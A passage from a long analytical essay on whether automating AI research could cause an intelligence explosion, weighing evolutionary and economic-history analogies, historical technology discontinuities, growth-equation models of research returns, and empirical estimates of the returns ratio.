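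He noted that AI developers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of them. Developers also understand little of what goes on inside the systems they train, and may have trouble specifying the abilities they want. If they train on whatever is easy to measure and hope the skills carry over, they could miss something important for the same reason evolution did.

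This weakens Christiano's reply but doesn't refute it. A sudden rise in an ability that evolution wasn't selecting for is weak evidence about an ability that thousands of people are trying to improve, so the reply still blocks the direct inference from apes to AI, though it doesn't show that AI progress will be smooth.

Biology offers some support for Christiano's premise. Arold (2020), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, reviews evidence that the human brain is more or less a scaled-up primate brain, though its parts did not all grow in proportion. Much of the difference from other primate brains arises because the rapid brain growth of the foetus continues into infancy, which required changes in the activity of a few regulatory genes. Elephants, whales and some birds independently evolved many of the mental and social abilities found in apes. Arold asks why human-like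 intelligence evolved only once when flight evolved several times, and proposes that the social and emotional complexity that comes with such intelligence usually makes it a disadvantage.

The scaling result helps both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares cite our brains' similarity to a chimpanzee's as evidence that more of the same components can produce something new. But if our brains contain no new component, it is harder to say what crossed a threshold. Arold's speculative proposal would undercut another of Yudkowsky's arguments, that if intelligence had become steadily harder to improve, other species would have had time to catch up with us. If greater intelligence did them no good, they wouldn't have caught up even with enough time.

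### Brains or culture

Most of the gap between what humans and chimpanzees can do opened long after our brains had reached their present size. A person raised alone in a forest would not invent writing or rockets. On this view, the most important change was the ability to accumulate knowledge across generations, and the human brain matters mainly because it made that possible.

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence from *techne*, a Greek word. They define intelligence as an individual's cognitive capacity, and techne as a more general ability to solve problems, including with tools and other technology. Human techne has improved enormously over recorded history, while human intelligence has changed little. Jebari and Lundborg add that people differ more in techne than in intelligence, and infer that machines would take a long time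 to pass through the human range.

The distinction is sound, and it exposes a flaw in the popular version of the human-origins argument. Crediting the moon landing, a feat of techne, to a fourfold increase in brain size compares a change in individuals with an achievement of a civilisation. The inference to a slow transition is weaker. How long machines take to cross a range depends on their speed as well as the range's width, and they start with access to most of the tools and writings that people took thousands of years to produce.

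That head start also weakens the case for a human-style jump. If our ancestors advanced quickly because they became able to pass on what they learned, AI systems can't repeat the event, because they learn from human writing from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that, for this reason, language and science may not act as thresholds for AI. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope rejects the analogy altogether. He disputes the argument that evolution built human minds that then gained abilities far faster than evolution could supply them, and that AI training will produce minds that do the same.

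Yudkowsky had anticipated the cultural explanation in 2013. He argued that chimpanzees with a perfect means of sharing knowledge would still never understand linear algebra, so brains and culture were both necessary. He also doubted that a species as young as ours had already gained most of what it could from communication. AI systems might be able to transfer a complete skill from one to another or make a thousand copies of an expert, which people can't do. But he acknowledged that going from no accumulated knowledge to a little could be worth far more than going from a little to a lot.

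Raw growth records, as he says, can't settle whether a gain was the last of its kind. They also don't show that human ability is a special point for machines. *Homo erectus* was well short of modern human ability, and its abilities were already growing. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) objects to the common assumption that human-level intelligence is a tipping point, and asks whether an average human or the cleverest who ever lived would set the level. Even if apes did cross a threshold, we have no reason to expect machines to cross theirs at the same level of ability.

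### Only the winners can ask

If there is a threshold for human-level intelligence, only a species that has crossed it can ask how it did so. Our existence is therefore weak evidence of how probable the crossing was.

Yudkowsky thinks this matters less for the last few million years than for what came before. He imagines a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, each of which normally takes much longer than that. The lucky few who open all five will have spent about as long, on average, on a lock that normally takes ten hours as on one that normally takes a hundred. In the same way, if evolution needed several very improbable steps to produce us, we should expect them to be spread widely over the history of life, perhaps hundreds of millions of years apart, however improbable each one was.

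An improbable evolutionary step is unlikely to have occurred in the few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, because that period is so short. That change was therefore probably about as easy as it looks, although there may have been an improbable step earlier, say between spiders and lizards. He adds that a step that was hard for evolution needn't be hard for engineers, who easily make freely rotating wheels, which evolution almost never produces.

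The reasoning deals with hidden difficulty but not with the small sample, since our lineage is the only known case of takeoff. Elephants and whales also have large brains and rich social lives, but they have not developed technology like ours.

### Farming, industry and the next growth mode

Economic history offers more than one case. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits curves to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. Hanson, an economist and Yudkowsky's main opponent in the 2008 debate, treats history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. One version of his model adds four exponential curves. The other, which he prefers, uses three curves and lets each transition be sharp or gradual.

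| Growth mode | Doubling time, three curves | Became dominant | Doubling time, four curves | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | none | none | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 15 years | 1903 |

In the three-curve version, farming replaced hunting abruptly because the two competed for land and labour. Industry grew more gradually alongside farming, and each helped the other.

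If a new mode speeds up growth by as much as earlier ones did, the next doubling time will be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The precision is illusory, because the estimate rests on three ratios between successive doubling times, and one of them compares the hunting economy with a different quantity, the growth of animal brains. The four-curve version fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7, and gives a doubling time anywhere from about three weeks to four years. In another version of the abstract, Hanson said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster mode within the next century.

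The industrial estimate hasn't held up well either. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 12 percent a year, but the world economy has been growing at roughly 3 percent.

The early data are very thin. Only two population estimates, one for two million BC and one for about 750,000 BC, cover the time before 10,000 BC, which is more than 99 percent of the period. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel traced one widely used series, for 10,000 to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in an old book. Small errors in population figures can greatly change the estimated growth rate. Growth from 200 million people in AD 1 to 450 million in 1500 implies a doubling time of about 1,300 years, but a starting figure of 300 million implies about 2,600 years.

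Garfinkel tested a rival account, in which growth rates rose continuously with the size of the economy (hyperbolic growth), and found very little support for it. A one-off speed-up around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well. A commenter objected that the figures since 1500, which are the most reliable, fit continuous acceleration better than separate exponential modes, and that a model with more adjustable numbers should fit better anyway. Figures for earlier centuries are less reliable, so they don't do much to support either side.

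Even if Hanson's modes are real, they are evidence for something weaker than a growth threshold. The doubling time is constant within each mode, so the growth rate rises only at the transition. A comparable change in AI would make progress much faster, but it would not make progress keep accelerating.

A transition can also happen without any change in what causes it. If an economy of 1,000 units grows 3 percent a year, and a new sector of one unit alongside it doubles every year, the two together at first grow by 3.1 percent a year. Five years later they grow by 5.6 percent, and after ten years by 45 percent. National statistics would show a sharp break, although neither sector's growth rate changed. Hanson suggests looking for the next growth mode as something small that is already growing at the new rate. He also suggests that thresholds in the ordinary sense could exist, because some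 ways of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

### How often technology jumps

A single technology can also leap ahead of its trend. The research group AI Impacts studied how often this happens, to provide a baseline for AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship sizes to superconductors. The researchers looked for inventions with a reputation for sudden progress, found historical data on a relevant measure and extended the earlier trend. They then expressed each departure from the trend in years of progress at the old rate. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new value of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

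A jump counted as large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and as robust if it clearly departed from a well-defined trend. Ten events met both standards.

| Event | Measure | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
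| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
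| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one such jump. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat this figure as a loose upper limit for similar trends. An independent count, described in the discussion of *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. The person who compiled it supposed that perhaps a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or 8 percent of the 50.

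Large robust jumps were rare, occurring about once per trend every thousand years, but they accounted for 14 percent of all the progress in the study. The two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around 2012, contained no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is about growth speeding up, and a trend can jump once and then continue at its old pace. The most relevant result may therefore be how often jumps coincided with changes in the rate of progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. European book production also grew faster after the printing press, with its doubling time falling from 104 years to 43, but the researchers found no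 clear jump in output at the time. Grace calls the link between jumps and rate changes a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

Under one definition, a takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. AI Impacts also applied this definition to the history of the whole economy, asking whether output had ever doubled in some period without first completing a doubling in four times that period or less. It found two apparent cases, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC, a time for which the figures are largely guesswork.

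### Checking a historical comparison

These cases suggest four questions to ask of anyone who cites a past jump as evidence about AI.

Whether progress looks like a jump depends on what is measured. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so it was faster than a ship only for messages shorter than about 1,400 words. Jumps were much more common in single features of products, such as a ship's size, than in measures of how well something served its purpose. Progress in AI can likewise be smooth on one measure and abrupt on another. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites the AI Impacts study to support its assumption that general capabilities will rise fairly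 smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but it doesn't assume they will rise smoothly over calendar time. If AI systems take over the research, effort could rise sharply, and progress that is smooth relative to effort would be abrupt in calendar time. The low rate of past jumps is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion.

The size of a jump depends on what the observer would have expected without it. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it some 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But warship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The same curve was about to predict ships of unlimited size, yet the *Great Eastern* was unprofitable and nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years. Faster-than-exponential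 growth can therefore stop abruptly.

Sparse data can make steady growth look like a jump. AI Impacts had figures on book production only every 50 or 100 years, so a point a century ahead of the trend was unsurprising. The evidence on human evolution is limited to one successful lineage and some scattered skulls. Steady improvement in language models can also look like a leap if only five models cover a vast range of computing power. The DeepMind report describes later work that predicted supposedly sudden abilities from smoother underlying trends. All-or-nothing scoring can have the same effect as sparse data, as in the earlier example of the 20-step projects. But the DeepMind report points out that the rise isn't always an illusion, because users often need the whole answer to be right.

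Nuclear weapons came from a new source of energy and an enormous increase in spending. A participant in the discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that producing enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the work, although people often credit the weapons' suddenness to the physics of critical mass alone. Another participant disputes such attempts to explain the jump away. Software has no literal critical mass, so comparing an intelligence explosion to nuclear weapons requires a substitute, such as a measured return on each round of improvement.

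Aircraft may be a better model. Early planes were about as fast as ocean liners but couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic, so for years their gains in speed didn't affect the record for crossing it. When their range reached the required 1,600 miles or so, the record speed roughly quadrupled, because it now reflected all those gains at once. Missiles are a stricter case, because an unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all. AI research would follow the same pattern if, as in the earlier example of the 100-day project, the largest gain in speed came when machines took over the last human tasks.

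Grace points out that someone who had followed the speed of rockets as well as planes could have predicted the missile jump. The equivalent for AI would be tracking how much of a project systems can complete without help, as well as how quickly they do the parts they can already manage.

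## When improvement feeds on itself: the growth condition

None of the technologies in these historical cases did its own research, so the cases can't show what happens when one does. If AI did, better AI would speed up research by adding to the workforce, but research would also slow as the easiest discoveries ran out. AI progress is past the growth threshold if the first effect outweighs the second.

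*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) illustrates this with a toy example. An AI researcher writes one paper a month. The papers make AI software more efficient, so the same computers can run more AI researchers. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

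If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes 1.5 months, the third takes about 1.1, and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. If this went on forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

Discoveries get harder in both cases, so diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. They prevent acceleration only if each doubling takes at least twice as much work as the one before.

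### Three kinds of growth

An equation makes the example general. Let A stand for capability and dA/dt for the speed at which it rises:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, sets how strongly capability affects its own growth. When A doubles, the speed rises by a factor of 2^p. But the next doubling also has twice as far to go, since getting from 2 to 4 is a bigger step than getting from 1 to 2. So it takes 2/2^p times as long as the last one, which is the same as 2^(1−p). There are three possibilities:

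- If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. At p = 0.5, it takes 1.41 times as long.
- If p is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. This is exponential growth.
- If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At p = 2, it takes half as long.

In the third case the equation also has a singularity. If the first doubling takes a time D and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, with q below 1, then infinitely many doublings take a total time of D/(1 − q). If D is one year and q is one half, the total is two years.

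Even if the exponent p is above 1, the singularity can be very far off. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) was surprised that raising the exponent from 1 to 2 produced a singularity. He then found that as the exponent falls towards 1, the singularity comes later but still occurs. For a quantity now growing at 10 percent a year, it comes in 10 years if p is 2, in 100 years if p is 1.1, and in 1,000 years if p is 1.01. So knowing that p is above 1 is little help in predicting the next decade unless we also know how far above 1 it is and how fast growth is at the start.

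### Where the exponent comes from

The usual way to find p for AI research starts from an equation by the economist Charles Jones. In earlier growth models, a larger research effort led to permanently faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial economies contradicted this, and proposed a modified model. In the notation that AI researchers now use, its central equation is:

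dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The other two symbols describe the two ways in which research gets less rewarding:

- λ (lambda) measures crowding. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. Jones takes λ to be at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
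- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same researchers, each doubling of technology takes 2^β times as long as the last.

Computer chips are a well-known example of the second effect. Jones and three co-authors found in a 2020 study that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, as he notes in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*.

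If the number of researchers stays the same, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress slows. In Jones's account, the world economy avoided this because population growth kept increasing the supply of researchers. Population responds slowly, if at all, to better technology, whereas a software workforce improves as soon as someone installs the new version.

To apply the equation to AI, suppose machines do all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power available to run them, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting L = C × A into Jones's equation gives:

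dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C doesn't change, everything in front of A is a constant and plays the part of k. The growth exponent is therefore

p = 1 + λ − β

and it is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Keeping C fixed isolates the software loop. Progress would be faster if companies also bought more chips, but some of the push would then come from outside the loop.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. After efficiency doubles once, the same workforce would need 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as long to double it again. But the workforce has also doubled, so it makes progress 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as fast. The next doubling therefore takes 1.41/1.74, or about 0.81, times as long as the last. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last. The table shows both cases, starting from a first doubling of six months, with steady growth for comparison.

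| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ equal to β | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent p | 1.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.81 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Tenth doubling | 4 weeks | 6 months | 3 years 3 months |
| First ten doublings together | 28 months | 5 years | 15 years |
| Singularity | after 32 months | none | none |

The cases differ little over the first two doublings, which take just under 11 months in the first column and a little over 13 in the last. The gap grows with further doublings, and its size after ten depends on whether λ and β stay constant throughout. The values used here only illustrate the arithmetic, and current estimates of the real ones are too uncertain to show which column is closer to the truth.

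### Two different numbers called r

Many papers state the growth condition in terms of the returns ratio, λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The ratio is 1.6 in the first column of the table and 0.625 in the last.

Growth rates also show why a ratio of 1 is the dividing line. In Jones's model, if research labour grows by 10 percent a year, efficiency eventually grows by 10 percent times the ratio. With a ratio of 1.6, that is 16 percent. If the software is itself the research labour, that labour then grows by 16 percent, which supports efficiency growth of about 26 percent, and the rate keeps rising. With a ratio of 0.625, labour growth of 10 percent supports efficiency growth of only about 6 percent, which in turn supports about 4 percent.

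Progress accelerates when the returns ratio is above 1, which is also when the exponent p is above 1, because p − 1 equals β times (the ratio minus 1). *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the relation in this form. That paper and Forethought use the letter r for the ratio, while Ord uses it for the exponent. The two are easy to confuse because they have the same critical value. Someone who mistook the ratio of 1.6 for an exponent would expect each doubling to take 0.66 times as long as the last, when the right figure is 0.81.

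The ratio alone doesn't determine the pace. Forethought can convert it directly into doubling times because its calculation leaves out crowding and so treats λ as 1. In the first column of the table, the same conversion would give 0.77 instead of 0.81. The difference is small for one doubling but grows over ten.

### More researchers or better ones

In this derivation, A is efficiency, so the explosion produces more and more copies of the same researcher. Ord says "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems that can do research could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

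*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions whether having more researchers can make up for lower ability. Under Jones's equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, finds this implausible. He splits research into many tasks, some of which only people can do at first. AI progress helps by getting more work out of each chip on the tasks machines can already do (efficiency) and by adding to the list of those tasks (capability).

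The tasks depend on one another, so the slower kind of progress sets the long-run pace. If only efficiency improves, research is eventually limited by how fast people finish the tasks that machines can't do. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, so less of each gets done. An explosion therefore requires each kind of progress to meet its own condition, and exceeding one by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other.

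Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, as before, and efficiency doubles with each doubling of technology. Efficiency alone would then produce an explosion. But suppose also that each doubling shrinks the share of tasks only people can do by 13 percent, and that extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little on another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.6). The limit that human work sets on research then rises only 1.41-fold per doubling. In the long run, each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last, so progress slows. If the human share shrank by 24 percent each time, the limit would also double, and each doubling would again take 0.81 times as long as the last.

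In Tadepalli's model, the human share never reaches zero, but an explosion can still happen if it shrinks fast enough. The model's growth condition can therefore hold without full automation of AI research, the most common candidate for a capability threshold. This doesn't conflict with Ord's lower bound, which assumes that machines can already do every task. Tadepalli's model is more informative about the years before that point. But it covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of research compute, the computing power for their experiments, would stop an explosion.

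### The early models and their infinities

Ord credits two computer scientists with linking machine labour to machine efficiency long before the recent papers. In the usual summary of Ray Solomonoff's speed explosion, which reaches infinity in four years, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so p is 2. In Jones's terms, λ is 1 (no researcher duplicates another's work) and β is 0 (ideas never get harder to find), which is the most favourable case his equation allows.

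Solomonoff's own version, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was more detailed. In it, the price of computing halves every four years because human computer scientists keep improving the machines. Once there are as many artificial scientists as human ones, the price halves every two years. The number of artificial scientists depends on how much people spend on them. If one year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much ability as the whole human field has, the equations reach infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. A hundredfold cut in spending makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from artificial scientists lowering the price of computing, which lets the same budget buy more of them.

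He didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and that this one depended on computing continuing to get cheaper at the same exponential rate, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies. But he thought the field's capacity could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of the middle case.

In the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), people add to knowledge at a steady pace, and computers add to it in proportion to their speed, which rises exponentially with knowledge. Computers cross no special level on the way to the singularity. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, then almost nine years before the singularity, computers are only 5 percent faster than they would have been without their own help. Two years before it,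 they contribute as much research as people do and are twice as fast as people alone would have made them. Three and a half months before it, they are about ten times as fast.

Moravec thought his assumption about speed was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker versions and still found singularities, except when speed rose in proportion to knowledge.

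A curve with a singularity can fit the past very well and still fail to predict the future. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population. It reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. On that day a little over eight billion people were alive, and the population's growth rate had been falling since the 1960s. Ord defends these models by arguing that they need to fit only part of the path. If growth follows the curve over many orders of magnitude and then levels off, the curve has still predicted something important.

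The date is the least reliable part of any such forecast. Li and colleagues replaced smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random, more often as capability rises. In their model, randomness doesn't change the threshold, so an explosion is certain if the returns ratio is above 1 and impossible otherwise. But randomness does make the date uncertain, and that uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left. If a forecaster who knows p and k exactly could be off by a third of the remaining time with three years to go, they could still be off by a third of it with three months to go. For someone who doesn't know p and thinks it could be any value just above 1, the average wait is infinite, even though the explosion is certain to happen.

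### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. If a system improves by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on, it outgrows every exponential. But it never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of months have passed by any given date.

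The doublings can also keep getting shorter without adding up to a finite time. Suppose the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on. The third and fourth together last more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight and so on, so the total time eventually passes any limit. There are 83 doublings in about the first five years and more than 12,000 in the first ten, but the number remains finite at any date.

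Ord gives a general test. If capability rises at a speed f(A), gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a journey takes its distance divided by its speed. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

There is a singularity if this integral is finite and the speed never falls to zero on the way. With f(A) = A² and a start at A = 1, the integral is 1. With f(A) = A × log(A), it is infinite, and capability grows as an exponential of an exponential, with doublings much like those in the imagined series.

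The second formula isn't far-fetched. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each is a little more productive when there are more colleagues to learn from, total output could rise as A × log(A). The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the word "singularity", preferred this form because it doesn't produce a mathematical singularity. But Ord concedes that equations like these leave only a narrow zone between exponential growth and a singularity, and that a little crowding could push growth out of it.

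Growth that leads to a singularity isn't necessarily faster over the range that matters. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software can improve by about 13 factors of ten, or 43 doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If the next takes half a year, the one after that a third of a year, and so on, growth never reaches a singularity, but all 43 doublings take only about four years and four months. If each doubling instead takes 0.81 times as long as the last, growth does lead to a singularity, but the same 43 doublings take about a year longer.

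### Loops take time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, improvement happens in cycles, because someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord argues that this makes a singularity much harder to reach.

With f(A) = A² again and A starting at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each trip round the loop instead takes one unit and adds the square of the current capability, A is 2 after the first trip, then 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million. This is extremely fast, but every value is finite, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity.

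Ord therefore tracks two things separately: how much each loop adds and how long it takes, which he calls the generation time. His theorem says that capability has a singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The generation times have a finite sum, so infinitely many loops fit in before some date.
2. Capability eventually passes every finite level as the loops continue.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many loops finish by any date, so capability is still finite. If the second fails, capability stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many loops. If both hold, capability passes every level before the date reached by adding up all the generation times. The gains can shrink from one loop to the next, as long as their total has no limit.

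The theorem is about where growth ends up, not how fast it happens, so a system without a singularity can still grow much faster than one with a singularity. Ord contrasts two cases. In the first, the nth loop takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. In the second, the nth loop takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity, because only its loop times have a finite sum. But if both start at A = 1, then after four loops, or about two units of time, the first system's capability has 620 digits, while the second's is about 3. The second system reaches its singularity after about 100 units.

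The test can't use doubling time in place of generation time. If each loop in the squared example takes a year, the doubling time falls from 12 months in the first loop to about 8 in the second, 4 in the third and 2 in the fourth. It approaches zero even though every loop still takes a year, because each loop adds more than the last. *What Improves, Who Drives It* likewise warns that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily shorten the next, and lists the growing resources needed to check improvements among the things that could hold back growth.

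Li and colleagues get a similar result from a different model. Any fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research, however short, removes the singularity, but growth is still faster than exponential if the returns ratio is above 1. In the long run, the number of digits in A is multiplied by roughly that ratio in every delay period. So objections to infinite growth, including the correct one that nothing physical becomes infinite, don't change the growth threshold.

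### What happens when the loop can't get shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A loop in AI development can take decades (developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology), months (training a new model) or seconds (rewriting the tools around an existing model). The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, and he expects their gains to run out quickly if the rest stays the same. Forethought notes that more efficient algorithms could shorten training runs, which would let progress accelerate for a while, but a shorter run still takes some time.

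If the generation time has a floor and each loop improves capability by a constant percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the loops get shorter. The growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
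4. Capability approaches a limit and levels off.

The floor may not help much. Suppose each loop doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each later one is 25 percent shorter than the one before. Without a floor, there is a singularity after four years, when capability becomes infinite. With a floor of one month, capability doubles every month after the ninth loop, which ends about three years and eight months from the start. By the four-year mark capability has grown about 4,000-fold, and it grows another 4,000-fold in the year after that. If each loop adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, the outcome is much milder because growth settles into a straight line.

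The returns ratio, r, must eventually fall below 1 because of computational and physical limits (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). Ord warns against assuming that this happens only at the limits of intelligence itself. Growth could stop much earlier, at the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow, or because of a weakness in the system that started the process. Passing the growth threshold therefore does not guarantee reaching superintelligence.

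### Faster without accelerating

The tenfold speed-up that Ord considers dangerous in itself does not require crossing a growth threshold, because it changes k to 10k in the equation dA/dt = kA^p and leaves p unchanged. Each doubling of A then takes a tenth as long, and the ratio between one doubling time and the next stays the same.

In the table's slowing case, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, and the first ten take 15 years. A tenfold speed-up cuts that to 18 months, while the accelerating case at its original pace needs 28 months. So the slowing process reaches a thousandfold improvement sooner than the one heading for a singularity. But the next ten doublings take the slowing process 12 years, even with the speed-up, and the accelerating one three and a half months.

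A jump in k could come from a single event, such as machines taking over research and greatly enlarging the workforce. Crowding limits the gain from extra labour. At λ = 0.5, a tenfold speed-up takes 100 times as much research labour. Forethought argues that AI could supply that much, because the chips that train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. It guesses that the doubling time of software efficiency would fall from about six months to a month or two. In another example, the first doubling after automation takes one month and the returns ratio is 0.7, well below the threshold. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, yet software improves about 30-fold in under a year.

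Ord's reasons for worry apply to a constant speed-up as much as to an explosion. AI companies could release much more capable systems each time, leaving society fewer chances to learn from the problems of intermediate ones. Safety research and public decisions might not speed up along with capabilities. If progress were ten times faster, a law that takes two years to pass would arrive after 20 years of progress at the old pace, and a company three months behind the leader would trail by what used to be two and a half years of work.

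## Estimating whether the growth condition holds

A one-off speed-up can happen above or below the growth threshold, but whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the returns ratio. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Nobody has yet fully automated an AI laboratory, so researchers estimate the ratio from historical data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew.

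### Estimates from past growth rates

If software improves at a steady rate, the ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains that in the conventional model these two growth rates are enough to show whether an explosion would follow full automation.

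Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed ways of making such estimates in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). According to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they thought the returns might be high enough for a singularity, but their evidence was imperfect and varied between contexts. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 Forethought paper, the source of the earlier example of AI researchers writing papers, also drew on the history of software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that neither study found that software progress would accelerate with a fixed supply of human labour. Any acceleration would have to come from AI adding to the research effort.

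*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated the ratio for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. It used the number of published papers in each field as the input and existing estimates of software efficiency as the output. The central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, and highest for language models. But the uncertainty was very large, and the range of estimates included values both below and above 1.

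A count of papers on language models misses much of the research behind them. For example, the models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and that idea owes a lot to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's own inputs. After the release of ChatGPT, the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing two thirds of the weight because they guessed it took about two thirds of the research budget. Together the inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew about 3-fold, which gives a ratio of about 0.96.

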